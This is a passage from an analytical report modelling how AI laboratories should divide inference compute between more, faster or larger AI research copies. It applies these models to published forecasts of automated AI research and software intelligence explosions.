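Haiku gained far more from an adviser but still scored about 29 percent below Sonnet alone, according to Osher's *The Advisor Strategy*. If that is a relative difference, Sonnet scored about 58 percent, and Haiku with an adviser solved nearly five times as many tasks per dollar. That would be a bargain for a laboratory that has plenty of tasks and can check answers easily, but Sonnet might be better, despite its price, for one that needs a particular hard problem solved.

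Osher, a consultancy, concludes that advisers help most when the executor is weak and the task needs real planning. This is plausible because a weak executor has more room to improve. But the published scores for Sonnet and Haiku come from different benchmarks, so the difference between them could also be due to the tasks. All the scores come from Anthropic, which sells the models.

According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the arrangement is a poor fit for single questions with one reply, because there is nothing to plan, and for tasks where every step needs the large model's full ability. The second case corresponds to a p close to 1 in the cost formula. Anthropic also expects Haiku with an adviser to cost more than Haiku alone but less than a larger executor.

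The adviser can also be the smaller model. Chawla's *Advisor Strategy in Agents* describes a method from UC Berkeley that trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write advice for another model, whose parameters stay fixed. This would make sense if training gave the small model knowledge that the other lacked, as in the example with two kinds of skill.

### A large model that plans

In the opposite arrangement, a large model divides up the work and small models carry it out. The large model then deals with every task, but does only part of each one. Suppose it does a fraction a of the work it would have done alone, and the small models use m times as many tokens for the rest as the large model would have needed. The cost relative to the large model alone is

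cost = a + (1 − a) · c · m

This is below 1 whenever c·m is below 1, regardless of a. If small models use a tenth of the compute per token, they could use up to ten times as many tokens before the team lost its advantage. At c = 0.31, they could use only about three times as many.

Most of the saving can come from delegating the reading. In the research system Anthropic built in 2025, *subagents* search in parallel and pass their findings to a lead agent. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System*, the company's account of it, describes search as a form of compression. Each subagent explores one aspect of the question in its own context and sends only the most important information to the lead.

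If ten subagents each read 96,000 tokens and return a 1,000-token report, the lead reads 10,000 tokens instead of 960,000. At $5 per million tokens, the lead's reading costs 5 cents instead of $4.80. If the subagents' tokens cost 31% as much, their reading costs about $1.50, bringing the total to about a third of the cost of the lead reading everything. The lead's shorter context also needs a smaller KV cache, so the large model can run faster or more copies of it can run at once.

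The number of subagents a lead can manage now depends on the length of their reports instead of the number of questions. A thousand subagents that each send 1,000 tokens would fill a million-token context. A lead with that many subagents needs shorter reports, or intermediate agents that condense them further.

ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone on research tasks. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance.

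These figures don't show that mixing model sizes caused the gain. If performance depends mostly on the number of tokens, the team may have done better because it used more of them. The factor of 15 compares the system with a chat, not with Opus 4 working alone as an agent, so we can't use it as m in the formula. In the equal-token comparison by Kim and colleagues, teams made large gains only on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into separate tasks. Anthropic's system likewise did especially well on questions with several independent directions. To isolate the effect of model size, Anthropic would have to compare the mixed team with a team made up only of Opus 4 copies on the same compute budget.

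The theory of knowledge hierarchies also gives a reason to expect planning to work better for some kinds of research than for others. Ide and Talamàs assume that much expert knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that experts can apply it to a problem but can't write down a plan for others in advance. A large model that leads a team by planning has to write such a plan. It can tell ten subagents which sets of papers to search, because none of them needs another's results. If it has to choose ten successive experiments and each choice depends on the previous result, it would have to plan again after every experiment, which raises a, the lead's share of the work. With c = 0.1 and m = 2, the team would cost 0.6 of what the large model costs alone if the lead did half of the work, compared with 0.28 if it did a tenth.

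## The best split under different assumptions

After dividing work between large and small models, a laboratory must still decide how many copies of each to run and how fast to run them. We derive rules for this from the budget identity and the power law for parallel work. The rules and worked figures below are our own calculations, not published results.

### Copies or speed

Let N₀ be the number of copies that a budget can run at standard speed. A copy at s times that speed writes s times as many tokens per second, and each token costs s^η times as much, where η is the speed cost exponent. The copy therefore uses s^(1+η) times the compute, and the budget can run

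N = N₀ · s^−(1+η)

copies. If they never wait for anything, their research output is proportional to

s · N^λ = N₀^λ · s^(1 − λ(1+η))

where λ is the parallel exponent. Output rises with speed only if the exponent of s is positive, which requires

λ < 1 / (1 + η)

The table gives the threshold for several values of η based on hardware and prices. It also gives the output of copies running at 2.5 times the standard speed, relative to standard copies on the same budget.

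| η | Where the value comes from | Speed pays if λ is below | Output at λ = 0.3 | Output at λ = 0.5 | Output at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | TileRT against conventional software | 0.67 | 1.66 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.76 | current fast-mode prices | 0.57 | 1.54 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| 1.4 | a conventional system from 25 to 260 tokens per second | 0.42 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 1.96 | Opus 4.6 fast mode at full price | 0.34 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

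At λ = 0.5, Anthropic's price cut changes the better choice from more standard copies to a fast copy. A fast copy does 2.5 times the work of a standard one. At the old price, it cost as much to run as fifteen standard copies, which together do 3.9 times the work of one (the square root of 15). At the current price, it costs as much as five, which do 2.2 times the work of one.

Forecasters' estimates of λ near the current size of a laboratory, 0.4 to 0.55, are just below the threshold for current prices. Fast mode would raise output by 31 percent at 0.4, but by only 3 percent at 0.55, Greenblatt's median, which is well within the error of these numbers. If λ is 1, faster tokens reduce output whenever they are more expensive than standard ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) in effect assumes a λ of 1, because it has laboratories use additional inference compute to run more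 instances, and research effort grows in proportion to their number.

On real hardware, η rises with speed, so a laboratory has to compare each further gain in speed with its own cost. Solving the condition for η shows that the laboratory should stop when the exponent for the next small gain reaches

η = (1 − λ) / λ

This is 2.3 at λ = 0.3, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 0.43 at λ = 0.7. Even a laboratory with a high λ should therefore take the first gains in speed, which require almost no extra compute.

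Under Erdil's formula for Llama 3 70B on H100s, going from one chip per copy to four makes each copy almost four times as fast at an η of about 0.04, which is worthwhile at any λ below 0.96. Going from four to eight has an η of about 0.26 and is worthwhile below 0.80. Going from eight to 26 has an η of about 1.8 and is worthwhile only below 0.36. So for any λ between 0.36 and 0.80, eight chips is the best of these four setups. The formula ignores network bandwidth, so the true thresholds are lower, but a sharp bend in the speed-cost frontier should still make the best speed less sensitive to λ than the table of constant exponents suggests.

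### When copies wait for experiments

Now suppose that a copy waits for its experiments and uses no inference compute while it waits, because the chips serve other copies in the meantime. With a thinking share of φ, its research cycle at speed s takes

T = φ/s + 1 − φ

and thinking takes up the fraction

θ = (φ/s) / T

of it. Consider a 1 percent increase in speed.

- The cycle gets θ percent shorter, so each copy completes θ percent more cycles.
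- Each copy also uses θ percent more compute, because it thinks more often, and a further η percent because each token costs more. The budget can therefore run θ + η percent fewer copies.
- Fewer copies reduce output by λ(θ + η) percent.

The net change in output is θ − λ(θ + η) percent, which is positive as long as

θ > λη / (1 − λ)

The laboratory should therefore raise speed until thinking takes up the fraction λη/(1 − λ) of the cycle. If thinking already takes up less than that at standard speed, which is always true when the fraction is above one, the laboratory should stay at standard speed.

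With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.76, output is highest when thinking takes 76 percent of the cycle. If copies think for 95 percent of the cycle at standard speed, the best speed is about six times the standard one. Thinking then takes 0.158 of the original cycle and the experiment still takes 0.05, so each copy completes 4.8 times as many cycles. The same budget runs only a nineteenth as many copies, however, and total output rises by 11 percent. Output would already be 8 percent higher at 2.5 times the standard speed, so choosing the wrong speed loses little.

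If thinking takes up half the cycle, its share is already below 76 percent, and no increase in speed would raise output. At 2.5 times the speed, each copy would complete 43 percent more cycles, but the laboratory could run only 35 percent as many copies, and output would fall by 15 percent.

The table gives the best speed for other values, with η fixed at 0.76.

| λ | Thinking should take up | Best speed at φ = 0.5 | Best speed at φ = 0.88 | Best speed at φ = 0.95 |
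|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% of the cycle | 2.1× | 15× | 39× |
| 0.4 | 51% | 1× | 7× | 18× |
| 0.5 | 76% | 1× | 2.3× | 6× |
| 0.6 | more than 100% | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The largest entries are unrealistic, since η would rise long before a copy ran 39 times as fast. The fastest service OpenAI has announced runs at up to 14 times the standard speed. But the table shows how quickly the best split changes with φ, which nobody has measured for AI research.

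Equivalently, extra speed is worthwhile only if λ is below φ/(φ + η), which equals the earlier threshold when φ is 1. In TasteVal, where the GPU was idle for about a sixth of a typical attempt, φ would be about 0.17 and λ would have to be below 0.18. For experiments like these, a laboratory should almost certainly run its copies at standard speed.

The formula's assumption that waiting takes no compute is a little generous. While a copy waits for an experiment, its KV cache has to stay in memory, or the chips have to process its text again when the experiment finishes. Counting this overhead gives the laboratory a reason to run fewer copies, which makes speed slightly more attractive than the formula implies.

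A lab could also run a copy fast only when something urgent depends on it. Anthropic keeps separate caches for fast and standard service, so a customer pays full price to have the conversation read again when first switching to fast mode. For 96,000 tokens, the median input for coding agents, the switch costs about 77 cents on Opus 5.5, as much as writing 19,000 tokens in fast mode. A lab that serves its own model might be able to move the cache between the two systems instead.

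### A larger model

Suppose a larger model costs m times as much per token at the same speed, and each of its copies does q times as much research. The budget runs N/m copies, and their output is q · (N/m)^λ. The larger model is better if

q > m^λ

Under the square-root relation, a model trained with ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times as much inference compute per token. To break even, each copy must be 3.2 times as productive at λ = 1, 1.8 times at λ = 0.5 and 1.4 times at λ = 0.3. Poor returns to parallel work therefore favor larger models as well as faster ones, because the laboratory loses less by running fewer copies.

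If the larger model also runs at a fraction v of the smaller one's speed, and copies never wait, the requirement rises to

q > m^λ / v^(1−λ)

For a model that costs ten times as much per token and runs at half the speed, the requirement is 4.5 at λ = 0.5. It falls to 3.9 when experiments take up half the cycle, because the lower speed matters less while copies are waiting. Long experiments therefore favor large, slow models over small, fast ones.

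The rule depends on how we measure a larger model's advantage. If q is the output of one copy, λ affects the answer. Some estimates instead give the number of small-model copies, Q, that would do the same work as one copy of the large model. In that case the larger model is better whenever Q is above m, whatever the value of λ, because the returns to parallel work diminish in the same way for both models.

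Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the advantage of a more capable model as a number of copies of a less capable one. They treat effective AI labor as proportional to K · C^γ, where K is inference compute and C measures the model's capability. They base C on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. One more point on the index is therefore worth as much as 16 to 35 percent more copies. They also cite estimates that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. Together, these figures make one copy of the larger model worth between 9 and 89 copies of the smaller one, while its tokens cost only 3.2 times as much.

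This would settle the matter in favor of large models if the estimate of γ applied to research, but the estimate is based on Villalobos and Atkinson's work on trading training compute for inference compute in benchmark tasks. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that it combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models. On routine work, where the small model rarely fails, Q is close to 1 and the small model is the better choice.

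### A ceiling on useful copies

The rules so far assume that another copy always increases research output. A laboratory that has reached Trammell's ceiling on useful copies should make those copies faster or more capable, even if λ is close to 1 below the ceiling.

Suppose a laboratory can afford 20,000 standard copies of a small model but can coordinate only 2,000. It can give each useful copy ten times the compute, which at η = 0.76 buys

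s = 10^(1/1.76) ≈ 3.7

times the speed. If the copies never wait, research output is 3.7 times that of 2,000 standard copies, whereas the other 18,000 copies would have added nothing.

The laboratory could instead give each of the 2,000 copies a model that uses ten times as much compute per token. This is better than extra speed only if it makes each copy more than 3.7 times as productive. In general, if the model uses m times as much compute per token and makes each copy q times as productive, the requirement is q > m^(1/(1+η)). Because the choice is now between a larger model and more speed, with the number of copies fixed, λ no longer matters.

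Waiting makes the larger model much more attractive here. If thinking takes half the cycle, ten times the compute per copy lets each copy think about 9.5 times as fast, since copies use no compute while they wait. But each copy completes only 1.8 times as many cycles, so the larger model would have to make each copy only 1.8 times as productive to match this gain. A laboratory with long experiments and more copies than it can coordinate should therefore use nearly all its additional inference compute on capability.

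If better coordination software would raise the ceiling, a laboratory might gain more from that than from changing the speed of its copies.

### Scarce experiment compute

Laboratories may also run short of experiments for their copies to learn from. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output however much there is of the other. A common formula for output from thinking H and experiments E, each with equal weight, is

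output = (½·H^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Epoch AI, quoted by Forethought, cites a σ of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. If the same value held for thinking and experiments, and the two started out in balance, doubling the amount of thinking would raise output by 38 percent. Ten times as much thinking would multiply output by 2.4, and no amount would multiply it by more than about 5.

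There is no good estimate of σ for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call the one direct attempt, by Whitfill and Wu, inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could estimate σ by giving teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

If H is s · N^λ, a shortage of experiments reduces the gain from both copies and speed but doesn't change the choice between them. Output still rises whenever H does, so the thresholds for λ are the same. The shortage does change the choice of model, because a better model thinks better and can also make each experiment more informative.

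Suppose the larger model needs 3.2 times as much compute per token and its copies think no better than the small model's, but they choose experiments worth 1.5 times as much. At λ = 0.5, switching to it divides H by 1.8. If thinking and experiments were in balance before the switch, output falls by 13 percent. If the laboratory had ten times as much thinking per experiment as in the balanced case, output rises by 10 percent. Experiment quality therefore matters more when a laboratory has more copies for each experiment it can run.

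A laboratory can use its spending to estimate roughly how much experiments matter relative to thinking. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that, if a firm minimizes its costs, a 1 percent increase in an input raises output by 1 percent times that input's share of spending. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 AI researchers will use 6 percent of the laboratory's compute and experiments 35 percent. If those were its only research inputs and it had divided its compute between them well, a 1 percent increase in the value of experiments would be worth about six times as much as a 1 percent increase in thinking. The larger model in the example would then be worth using if it made each experiment only about 10 percent more valuable. This is only an illustration, since laboratories publish neither share.

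TasteVal provides some evidence that models differ by far more than this. Jaffe and Sherburn found a compute multiplier of 2.30 for Opus 5.5, 1.29 for Opus 5.0 and 0.84 for Opus 4.8, so each GPU-hour was worth almost 80 percent more with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5.0. These are differences between model generations rather than model sizes, and all three confidence intervals overlap.

The best split also depends on what the laboratory wants. Opus 5.5's final score after 40 GPU-hours was only about 3 percent better than Opus 5.0's. Jaffe and Sherburn find that since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months, while final scores relative to the human expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months. A more capable model is therefore worth a lot to a laboratory that needs to reach a known level of performance with less experiment compute, but may be worth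 much less to one that wants the best result its compute can produce.

Running smaller experiments is only one way to deal with a shortage of experiment compute. Chan and colleagues also mention software that reduces the compute experiments need, and improvements that need no experiments. Finding these seems to require better thinking rather than more copies, which again suggests using a larger model or one that thinks for longer.

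A laboratory also has to decide how long to run each experiment. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) gave an agent 20 GPU-hours to find the smallest language model that predicts text to a given standard. With 20 minutes of training per candidate, the agent could test 60 candidates, and it found the smallest model. With up to 100 minutes each, it could test as few as 12, and these models predicted text better but were larger.

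The length of experiments also affects the best thinking speed. Suppose a copy thinks for ten minutes before each run. With 20-minute runs, φ is one third, and at η = 0.76 extra speed is worth the compute if λ is below 0.30. With 100-minute runs, φ is one eleventh, and λ would have to be below 0.11. A laboratory that moves to shorter experiments should also reconsider the speed of its copies.

### Tasks that only the larger model can do

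Under all the rules above, enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Chan and colleagues also doubt that even a very large number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

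Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. An AI model can do a share α of them, and human researchers have to do the rest. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so research output is

R = [ α^(1/σ) · X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is the human researchers' labor, X is the labor that the AI copies can supply on tasks they are able to do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI labor is so scarce that people would do better to help with the AI's tasks, R is L + X. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, the value in *GATE*, and considers a range from 0 to 0.83.

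We can use the formula to compare two models. Suppose a small model can do 80 percent of research tasks, and a large one can do 90 percent but uses 3.2 times as much compute on any task. The table gives research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone. The last column is for a laboratory that uses the large model only for tasks the small one can't do.

| AI labor if every copy is small (human labor = 1) | Small model only | Large model only | Both models |
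|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 100 | 33 | 29 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 131 | 196 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 271 | 310 |

With little compute, the small model is better, because there isn't enough AI labor even for the tasks that model can do. With a lot of compute, the small model's output approaches a limit of 62 however many copies run, because people still have to do a fifth of the tasks. The large model's limit is about 370. A laboratory that has to choose one of them should switch to the large model when it has enough compute for the small model to supply about 130 times as much labor as its human researchers do.

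The switching point falls to about 13 at σ = 0 and rises to about 1,300 at σ = 0.83. Using both models is at least as good as using either alone at every budget, since the laboratory doesn't have to use compute-heavy copies for routine work. In this formula, a laboratory with no human researchers would produce nothing if its model couldn't do some essential task, no matter how many small copies it ran.

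The shares of 80 and 90 percent are invented, but Tadepalli has a way to estimate how fast such shares grow. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If research tasks vary in length as METR's own tasks do, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 percent of the work that only people can do. To halve that work, as the large model does in the example, a model would need a horizon about 1.7 times as long, or 1.4 to 3.8 times as long across Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths. This assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, which only crudely describes what a larger model adds.

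Tadepalli's formula doesn't separate more copies from faster ones, because X measures only their total labor. It also leaves out experiment compute. A lab that used the formula to choose a model would still need the earlier rules to choose how fast to run it.

### How the split changes as the budget grows

With constant λ, η and φ, the best speed and the best model don't depend on the size of the budget. N₀ doesn't appear in any of the thresholds, so a laboratory that doubles its inference compute should run twice as many copies of the same model at the same speed. The split changes with the budget only if the returns to additional copies diminish faster than a power law, or if something other than the number of copies limits research.

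| Assumption | Best use of a fixed budget | Best use of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | copies at the lowest cost per unit of useful work | more copies |
| λ constant and below φ/(φ + η) | fewer, faster copies, until thinking takes up λη/(1 − λ) of the cycle | more copies at the same speed |
| λ constant and above φ/(φ + η) | standard speed, with a larger model if q > m^λ | more copies |
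| λ falls as the team grows | standard speed for a small team, higher speed for a large one | copies, then speed and size |
| Hard ceiling on useful copies | as many copies as are useful, as fast or as capable as the budget allows | speed until waiting dominates, then size |
| Scarce experiment compute | the model that chooses the best experiments | capability and longer thinking, or more experiment compute |
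| Some tasks beyond the small model | small copies for routine tasks, large ones for the rest | adding large copies once routine tasks are well supplied |

The most plausible assumption for an AI laboratory may be that λ falls as the team grows. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use numbers roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. These are deliberately cautious assumptions for a thought experiment, not estimates. At η = 0.76 the threshold is 0.57, which lies between the two values. On these assumptions, if copies never wait, the laboratory should add copies at standard speed until it has 4,000, then use any further compute to make those copies faster.

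With ten times the budget that 4,000 standard copies need, a laboratory could run the 4,000 copies 3.7 times as fast and get 3.7 times the research, whereas running 40,000 standard copies would get only twice the research. The laboratory should start adding copies again when the exponent for the next gain in speed exceeds 2.3. In AIRA2's fitted formula, by contrast, the number of agents and their running time grow together from the start.

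Budgets for AI researchers may be growing fast enough for this to matter soon. Cunningham and colleagues quote a statement by OpenAI in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They know of no data on how large the share is. Suppose a laboratory that could run 4,000 standard copies gets 100 times the inference compute, λ is 0.3 above that number, and copies never wait. We can compare its options at current price ratios:

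- 400,000 standard copies would do 4 times as much research as the original 4,000.
- 80,000 copies in fast mode would do 6.1 times as much.
- About 11,000 copies at six times the speed, on the terms OpenAI offers for GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, would do 8.2 times as much.
- 40,000 copies of a model that costs ten times as much per token would do more than any of these if each copy were more than 4.1 times as productive.

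## What published models of automated research assume

Forecasts of automated research estimate the rate of progress that a workforce of AI copies would produce. Most assume a fixed division of compute between the number of copies, their speed and their quality. We can use the thresholds above to check how much the results would change if that division were chosen freely.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes full automation and estimates how fast progress would then be. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*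 compares imaginary companies instead of fitting a formula.

| Model | Loss from parallel work | Thinking speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | λ = 0.5 | counts as extra copies | multiplies the value of experiments |
| Forethought | λ = 0.6 | counts in full at first, then as extra copies | counts as extra copies |
| METR's simpler model | none, since AI labor is never scarce | has no effect | raises the share of tasks that AI can do |
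| *Slow corporations* | λ = 0.7, then 0.3 | counts in full | every AI matches the world's best researchers |

### Speed as extra labor

The AI Futures Model divides coding into many tasks. On each task it adds human labor to AI labor, which is the compute assigned to the task times an efficiency that rises as models improve. It then combines the tasks into one total and raises that to the power 0.5, because parallel work has diminishing returns. Finally, it combines the result with experiment compute, using the formula given above for scarce experiments with an elasticity σ of about 0.87. Experiment compute also has diminishing returns, so ten times as much counts as only 4.5 times as much.

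These equations have no separate term for speed. A copy that thinks twice as fast counts as two copies, so every token has the same value, and a laboratory that could choose would always buy the cheapest. Under the rule derived earlier, a copy's extra speed counts in full and only extra copies have diminishing returns. Dean's 300,000 copies at 17 times human speed are worth about 2,300 people working in sequence if speed counts as copies (the square root of 5.1 million), and about 9,300 if speed counts in full.

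If thinking and experiments had equal weight and were balanced beforehand, four times as much thinking would roughly double research output. The gain would be smaller if thinking were already plentiful. The model's developers are very unsure how much experiments limit progress, and their 90 percent interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201.

Letting the laboratory choose how fast its AI researchers run would matter much less than counting speed in full. At λ = 0.5 and current fast-mode prices, switching from standard speed to fast mode raises effective labor by 12 percent, and research output by less.

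The model also assigns fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and automated coders. When a reader asked why it doesn't divide compute optimally, one of the developers answered that they had lacked the time and expected the change to affect the results less than other improvements. The developer had also been unsure what "optimal" should mean. For example, a company that wanted the most capable model by the end of a year would put all its compute into experiments and then switch all of it to training on a particular day, which seemed unnatural to the developer.

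The developer proposed calculating, as a check, how many extra experiment chips would make up for losing one chip that runs automated coders. The answer is always one in a well-divided laboratory, but the developer bet that it isn't in the model. *GATE*, by contrast, simulates how the division of compute between training and inference changes over time.

The AI Futures Model represents quality as *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Research effort is taste times the output of experiments and coding. In the original version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile got 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one, or a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation. AI taste improves with training, and the model doesn't assume that better taste makes tokens slower or more expensive.

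Suppose a model trained with ten times the compute uses 3.2 times as much inference compute per token, and thinking and experiments again have equal weight and start in balance. Running the larger model then cuts the output of experiments and coding by about 26 percent. To make up for this, its taste has to be 1.35 times as good, or 0.7 standard deviations better.

The 2026 updates changed the estimates but kept this structure. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised its estimate of how much AI currently contributes to coding. It also moved up by about 1.5 years the date when it expects AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A later update forecast the automation of coding mainly from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. In the median case, coding is fully automated at an uplift of 32, which becomes 5.7 with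 λ = 0.5. The developers also began to simulate the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast progress less likely.

An exponent of 0.5 can also come from work that AI doesn't speed up. In a note on how much AI helps researchers, METR (2026) assumes that output depends on code and on all other work, each weighted by the share of time researchers spend on it. If they spend half their time coding and AI gives them eight times as much code, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result is the same whether eight copies or one fast copy wrote the code, so mistaking this exponent for λ would wrongly suggest that fast copies are better.

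MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in effect sets λ to 1, so ten times the compute raises research effort tenfold, compared with about fourfold at λ = 0.6. Letting the laboratory choose how fast its AI researchers run would not change this estimate, because at λ = 1 faster tokens are never worth the extra compute. The estimate is more sensitive to the choice of λ.

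### Quality priced in copies

Forethought's model starts from the workforce in its interviews, 30 equally capable AI copies of each researcher at 30 times the thinking speed, but holds experiment compute fixed. Its formula for the pace of progress is

pace ∝ (s · N^λ)^α

with λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, where α is the share of progress that comes from thinking. Thirty times as many copies raise the pace 2.8-fold and thirty times the speed raises it 5.5-fold, for a total of 15. Forethought weighs this against surveys and other evidence and settles on a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

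At λ = 0.6, faster copies are worthwhile only if the speed cost exponent η is below 0.67. At current prices η is 0.76, so the laboratory should prefer standard copies. By Dean's exchange rate, 30 times human speed is 400 tokens per second, about 7.4 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol. The compute for 30 copies at that speed would run about 1,000 standard ones, which would raise the pace of progress by only 6 percent. At the η of 1.4 that SemiAnalysis's benchmarks imply for conventional systems, switching to standard copies would raise the pace by 55 percent, from a 15-fold speedup to a 23-fold one.

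Once the simulation starts, Forethought no longer treats speed separately. It converts any software improvement into an equivalent number of extra copies, so software has doubled when the gain is as useful as running twice as many copies. Doubling the number of copies multiplies the pace by 2^0.3, a 23 percent increase.

In an example from Tom Davidson, one of the model's two developers, making researchers one standard deviation better has the same effect as tripling their number, which speeds up progress 1.5-fold. The implied exponent is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or 0.37.

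That number already includes the shortage of experiment compute, as the forecasters' 0.4 may too. In the model's terms it is λ times α, so if α is 0.5, λ is 0.74, and fast mode would lower effective labor by 24 percent at current prices. If the number were λ itself, fast mode would raise effective labor by 38 percent.

If one standard deviation of researcher quality is worth three copies, a model that needs 3.2 times as much compute per token must be just over one standard deviation better to be worth running. Davidson calculated from his median assumptions that every tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research four times as fast. A second calculation, from a survey of researchers and an estimate by Greenblatt, gave only 2.2 times. If the pace of research rises with the number of copies to the power of 0.3, one copy of a model with ten times the effective training compute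 would be worth about 100 copies of the weaker one by the first figure and 14 by the second. Both are far above 3.2, so under these assumptions a laboratory should run the larger model.

Davidson accepts that converting researcher quality into extra copies fails if taken literally. Someone who speeds up progress tenfold would count as about 500 average researchers, though perhaps no number of them could do the same work. He defends the conversion because the model also assumes that adding copies helps without limit, and the two unrealistic assumptions should roughly cancel out. If most of the "copies" are really gains in quality, their value may well keep growing as more are added.

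This defense works only if the laboratory uses its gains to improve the quality of its researchers. If it ran more copies instead, it would face losses from parallel work, which the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project likewise objects that the number of parallel workers is a much less natural unit than research taste.

Forethought cites another estimate by Greenblatt, that a millionfold increase in effective compute might give a laboratory 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A laboratory starting with 30,000 copies at 30 times human speed would then have 30 million at 120 times human speed. The thousandfold increase in copies multiplies the work done by 63 if λ = 0.6, but only by 8 if λ = 0.3. With that many copies, a laboratory that could choose would probably want more of the gain to go to capability.

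Forethought's headline result is a probability of about 60 percent that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. A different λ wouldn't necessarily change this probability much. Whether progress accelerates depends on the *returns to research*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which must be above one. Forethought's median estimate from historical data is 1.2. At Forethought's values, each doubling of software takes 3 percent less time than the one before. Raising λ to 0.74 with the same returns increases this to 4 percent.

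### A model without a shortage of copies

METR's simpler model leaves out the number and speed of AI copies. It assumes that AI does a fraction f of research tasks so quickly that people are always the bottleneck. The rate of software progress is proportional to

(L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ

where L is human labor, C is compute, α and ζ are the returns to each, and the growing difficulty of finding improvements enters separately. Automating 90 percent of tasks lets people concentrate on the remaining tenth, which counts as ten times the labor. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies labor by another ten, but the model's range for α is only about 0.1 to 0.35, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2.

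In this model, more copies and faster tokens add nothing, so all spare inference compute should go to capability. Near full automation, ten times the effective compute divides the share of tasks left for people by 1.7 to 4.6.

The assumption that AI labor is plentiful needs checking, because the amount required grows quickly with automation. When a fraction f of the work is automated, AI has to do f/(1 − f) times as much work as people do to keep up. With 4,000 human researchers, that is the work of 36,000 people at 90 percent automation and 396,000 at 99 percent. At Dean's exchange rate between tokens and human work, Dean's AI workforce for early 2027 matches 5.2 million people, which is easily enough. At a million tokens per hour of human work, it matches only about 250,000, and AI labor would become the bottleneck at around 98 percent automation. With a larger model, this would happen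 at a lower level of automation. From then on, the laboratory would face the usual choice between running more copies, faster ones or larger ones.

METR's median date for 99 percent automation of AI research is in 2032. If laboratories could choose how to divide their inference compute, that date would probably change little, because it depends mainly on how quickly capability turns into automation and how fast improvements become harder to find. The division could matter more in the following years, as research output in the simulations rises to 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

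### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland's argument from losing researchers to gaining them rests on three imaginary companies, each with 10 million H100-years of compute in total.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | median of a leading AI company | a leading company after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
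| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. Under their cautious exponents, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is roughly equal to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. The step to NormalCorp multiplies time by 50 and staff by five, which at λ = 0.7 gives 154 times the effective labor. The step to AutomatedCorp multiplies both time and staff by 50, which at λ = 0.3 gives 162 times. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

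Greenblatt and Lifland stipulate that a fifth of the company's 10 million H100s runs the researchers, so each of the 200,000 copies uses ten H100s. They equate this with a fifth of an H100 for a copy at human speed, and note that they are ignoring the savings from running copies slowly. This assumes that η is zero.

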